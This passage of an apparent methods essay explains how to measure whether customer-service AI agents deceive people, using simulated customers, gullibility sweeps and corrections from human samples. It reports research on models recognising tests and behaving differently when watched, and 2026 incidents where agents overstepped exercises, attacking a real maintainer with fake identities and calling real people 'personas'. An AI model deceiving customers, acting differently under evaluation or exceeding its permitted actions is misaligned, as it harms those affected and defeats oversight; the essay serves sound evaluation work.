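| Agent B | .15 | .55 | 8.25% | .70 | 10.5% |

These figures leave out the background rate. If it is .05, the simulated results become 20% and 12.5% and the human results become 6.5% and 14.75%, so the ranking still reverses.

The developer would not have caught the error from the attempt rate, which also ranks A as the worse agent. The rate correctly identifies the agent that lies more often, but a company that used it to choose which agent to release would pick B and mislead more people. Since A lies twice as often, B does more harm whenever people's yield to B's lies, measured above the background, is more than twice their yield to A's. If human yields were .40 for A and .70 for B, A would still be the worse agent.

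Nobody has measured yields that differ this much. The best reason to take the possibility seriously is that Chen and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at predicting which arguments had changed people's minds.

### Agents that recognise the test

Recognition affects the attempt rate, because an agent may behave differently once it suspects that the customer is artificial. Simulated customers are often easy to spot. *TRACER* (2026) showed people two dialogues written for the same user profile, one by a real user and the other by a simulator, and asked which was human. People chose correctly over 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was a model trained to simulate users. An agent might still recognize the trained simulator, because it may notice things that people miss.

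Language models can recognise many tests when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Much of this recognition came from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". None of the test groups was a customer-service simulation, so we can't assume the figures apply to one.

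An agent that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily do so while working. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates unprompted awareness, where a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output, from prompted awareness, where someone asks it to tell tests from real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked about the purpose afterwards.

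Suppose the phone company's agent recognises 40% of its test calls and never lies in them. An observed attempt rate of 30% then means that it lied in half of the others, because $.30/.60 = .50$. More generally, if $\rho$ is the share of calls that it recognises and $a_R$ is its attempt rate in them, the rate in the remaining calls is

$$a_U = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - \rho\,a_R}{1-\rho}.$$

Reading $a_U$ as the rate in real use assumes that the developer knows which calls the agent recognised as tests, that those calls offered the same opportunities to lie as the rest, and that the agent treats unrecognised test calls as it would treat real ones. The estimate also depends on how recognition is measured. If the agent never lies when it recognises a test, a recognition rate of 2% gives an estimate of .31, while a rate of 45% gives .55.

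The assumption that $a_R$ is zero is the most doubtful. If the agent lied in 60% of the calls it recognised, perhaps because it thought nobody could be hurt, the same observed rate of 30% would mean that it lied in only 10% of the others. The observed rate would then overstate the danger threefold.

Recognition can mean that an agent concludes someone is testing its conduct, or only that it concludes its environment is artificial. Developers should label the two separately. *Trilemma* (2026) does this, with one label for runs in which the agent suspects an evaluation and another for runs in which it only notices the simulation, for example because the clock advances with every tool call. A single yes-or-no label per run also hides changes in the agent's view during the run. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the model often described the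 same targets as real at some points and simulated at others.

There is stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that recognition changes their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer and were much more aware that their conduct was being tested. Better training or greater awareness could explain the improvement, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim to know which. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, but it still attempted delivery in 32%, so noticing the simulation didn't reliably restrain it.

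How the developer has set up an agent may also affect whether it recognizes a test. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave models different characters and asked each a series of ethical questions. The character written to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Each character got all its questions in one conversation, which ran once, so the result is only illustrative. It is still a good reason to start each test in a new conversation.

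### Harder-to-spot simulations

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the simulated side of a conversation in Petri more convincing. At each turn, Petri's auditor drafts four candidate messages. A copy of the agent under test criticises each draft for anything that looks like a test, and the drafts go through two rounds of revision. Another copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs, and the most realistic one goes into the conversation.

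To measure the result, a copy of the agent compared pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and picked the more realistic one in each pair. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

| Agent under test | Test ranked as more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
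| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The method helped, but even the best result is well short of 50%. The tests also became longer, more gradual and less blatant, so the last column does not by itself show that three of the models had been behaving unusually well before. GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct came largely from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documents proving wrongdoing and no person to turn to. The more realistic tests rarely created that situation. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. A developer who makes a simulated customer more realistic should therefore count again how many opportunities the agent has to lie.

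Using real conversations avoids some of these problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues kept the opening part of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write only the next reply. All three of their measures of recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The phone company could take its openings from recorded calls, though these would not show what lies the agent would tell later or how the customer would respond. The method can also produce large errors. It underestimated the rate of one kind of deception, in which the model used a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product.

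*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by continuing real sessions with simulated turns. In its realism test, ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contain misconduct, so a judge can't pick out the test session just because the agent misbehaved in it.

### Real people called personas

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real person as simulated. Several incidents in 2026 looked like this. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking exercise with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer was not part of the exercise, but the agent called its human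 targets "personas".

Two days after AISI discovered this, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported similar attacks by its models during other tests. It attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation for the most serious case, another attack by Mythos 5, and said it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same tool results one at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

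Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar view of the AISI case. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work, after adding up to 16 statements to the summary indicating the maintainer was real and uninvolved. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly it said doing so would harm a real person. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

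The incidents therefore show that agents described real people as simulated, but not that this mistake caused the attacks. The description seems to have been at least partly an excuse for continuing. However, the maintainer in these follow-up experiments was simulated, and the model might have noticed. Not all the incidents fit the pattern either, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack.

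A phone agent has no instruction to attack anyone, so the incidents can't show how often it would make the same excuse. They do show that a developer shouldn't discard a lie just because the agent's reasoning called the customer simulated. That description is true in a test, but the agent might apply it to a real customer too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models, and recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when an agent says it is in a simulation.

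### Varying the simulated person

Before examining the simulated person, the developer should rule out a fault in the checker. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's reward function resets the database to work out the correct answer and leaves the database holding that answer. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, but Chen's program read the database afterwards and so compared the correct answer with itself. Rescoring 4,320 runs lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. Developers can easily copy two of Chen's tests, which check that a run fails when the agent does nothing and that the reference solution passes.

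The next step is to change the model that plays the customer. In UserProxyBench, that alone moved one agent's reward by 15 points. Suppose the phone company uses four models, runs 200 calls with each and observes attempt rates of .22, .28, .31 and .39, which average .30. Treating the 800 calls as one sample gives a 95% interval of about .27 to .33. Treating the four models as a sample of those the developer might have chosen gives about .19 to .41. More calls with the same four models would barely narrow this wider interval, which also doesn't account for differences between simulated customers and real people.

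### Sweeping gullibility from none to complete

A language model has no setting for gullibility, but the developer can use a separate program to control whether the simulated customer believes a lie. The program checks each of the agent's messages for a false fee. When it finds one, it selects at random whether the customer believes it, with probability $g$ that the customer does, and the language model only writes the matching reply. The developer then repeats the test with $g$ at several values between 0 and 1. If the program misses a lie, whether the customer believes it still depends on the language model's own tendencies.

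If customers who don't believe the lie stay at the background rate, the yield rate is $g + (1-g)b$ and the harm rate is

$$h = b + a\,g\,(1-b).$$

For the phone company, with $a = .30$ and $b = .05$, this gives:

| Gullibility, $g$ | Yield rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .05 | .05 |
| .25 | .29 | .12 |
| .50 | .53 | .19 |
| .75 | .76 | .26 |
| 1 | 1 | .34 |

The developer can now state a result without knowing how trusting real customers are. Even if customers believed every lie, about a third would keep an unwanted contract. If the company had decided beforehand to accept at most 10%, the agent would fail once customers believed more than about 18% of its lies. The question then becomes whether real customers are likely to be that trusting, which is easier to answer than whether the agent is safe in general.

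The bound is only as reliable as the attempt rate, which the sweep also tests. The program intervenes only after the agent has lied, so the share of calls with at least one lie should stay the same at every value of $g$, even if a sceptical customer hears more lies per call. If that share changes by more than chance would explain, something else about the customer changed too. This check isn't possible if the role specification says "be sceptical", because that instruction affects what the customer says from the start.

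When comparing agents A and B, the developer has to vary gullibility, $g$, separately for each agent. If both face the same $g$, A comes out worse at every value above zero, so the reversal never appears.

### Correcting the rest with a sample of people

A sweep shows what would follow from each level of trust, but finding the right level requires data from people. The developer can run a subset of the tests with people and use those results to correct the simulated ones. One method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to the evaluation of rankings.

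Suppose the phone company has saved 2,200 conversations, each ending just after the agent has lied about the fee. It picks 200 at random and shows each to a participant, who takes the customer's place and decides whether to cancel. The simulated customer decides in all 2,200. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the participant stays in conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f(X_i)$ be the simulated customer's decision in the same conversation. With $n = 200$ conversations that people also saw and $N = 2{,}000$ others, marked with a tilde, the estimate is

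$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first part is the simulated yield rate, and the second is the average amount by which people differed from the simulation. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the simulation's bias cancels out because both groups of conversations have the same expected simulated result. The method works even if the simulated customer is inaccurate, but the 200 conversations must be a random selection, and the participants must resemble the customers the company cares about.

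Suppose the simulated customer stays in 55% of the 2,000 conversations and 57% of the 200, while people stay in 31% of those 200. The corrected yield rate is $.55 + (.31 - .57) = .29$.

| Estimate | Yield rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers alone | .55 | .53 to .57 |
| People alone | .31 | .25 to .37 |
| Simulation corrected by people | .29 | .21 to .37 |
| The same, with less weight on the simulation | .30 | .24 to .37 |

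The simulation alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number. The ordinary correction is less precise than using the 200 people alone, because the simulated customer predicts individual decisions poorly and subtracting an unreliable prediction adds noise. Across the 200 conversations, both stayed in 50, only the simulated customer stayed in 64, only the person stayed in 12, and both left in 74. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the simulated results by a weight estimated from the data, here about .27. The simulation then adds about as much precision as 20 extra participants would, which is too little to justify running it 2,000 times. A better predictor would help more, and using the share of 50 copies that stay instead of a single decision should improve the prediction.

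Survey research gives some reason for optimism. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that uncorrected simulations of survey answers were consistently biased, but that a small set of human responses reduced the bias to below 5%. The same responses can't be used both to train the simulator and to correct its results, and with 1,000 responses, the best compromise was to use 60% to 80% for correction and the rest for training. Survey answers are easier to predict than responses to a persuasive conversation, so the phone company may not do as well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) treats the simulation in this kind of method as an inexpensive but imperfect source of information, which seems right here too.

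A developer with several kinds of lie also has to decide how to divide the participants among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses this problem for survey questions that no one has answered yet. The split should depend on how much the difference between people and simulation varies from one conversation to the next. If that difference varies twice as much for subtle lies as for crude ones, and both are equally common, subtle lies should get twice as many participants.

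With a yield rate of .30, the phone company's harm rate falls from .20 to about .13. This estimate still uses simulated values for the attempt rate and the background rate. To correct the background rate, the developer also needs to show participants honest versions of the conversations. Correcting the attempt rate requires participants to talk to the agent themselves, because a saved conversation already contains the lie. The same formula then works, with $Y_i$ recording whether the agent lied to the person and $f(X_i)$ recording whether it lied to a simulated customer with the same role specification. In either case, participants should face no real loss, and the developer should tell them afterwards what was false.

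### Wording the claim

Each kind of evidence supports a different sentence.

| Evidence | Claim that fits it |
|---|---|
| Calls with one simulated customer | The agent misstated the fee in 30% of calls with this simulated customer. |
| Calls with four simulated customers | It did so in 22% to 39% of calls, depending on the model that played the customer. |
| A gullibility sweep | At that 30% rate, between 5% and 34% of customers would keep an unwanted contract, depending on how many believed the lie. |
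| A random subset shown to people | About 30% of participants would keep the contract after reading one of these lies. |

None of these supports the claim that the agent will mislead 13% of the company's customers. That claim would require calls and participants that represent the company's real ones, and a measured rate for every term in the formula.

A finding of no lies needs equally careful wording. If the agent tells none in 200 independent calls, its true rate of lying in such calls could still be as high as about 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% interval. If it recognised 80 of those calls as tests, only the other 120 are evidence of how often it lies when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit rises to 2.5%.

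A report of a manipulation test should include:

- the model and version that played the person, its settings and the full role specification, and the same details for any judge
- the results of known-answer tests of the checker
- the attempt rate, per call and per opportunity, with the judge's error rates
- the yield rate and the background rate, each with the number of calls behind it
- results for each simulated person separately, and for each level of gullibility
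- the number of discarded runs for each agent, with reasons
- how often the agent recognised a test or a simulation, unprompted and when asked, and the results with and without those runs
- how many people took part, how the developer chose them and their conversations, and the figures before and after correction
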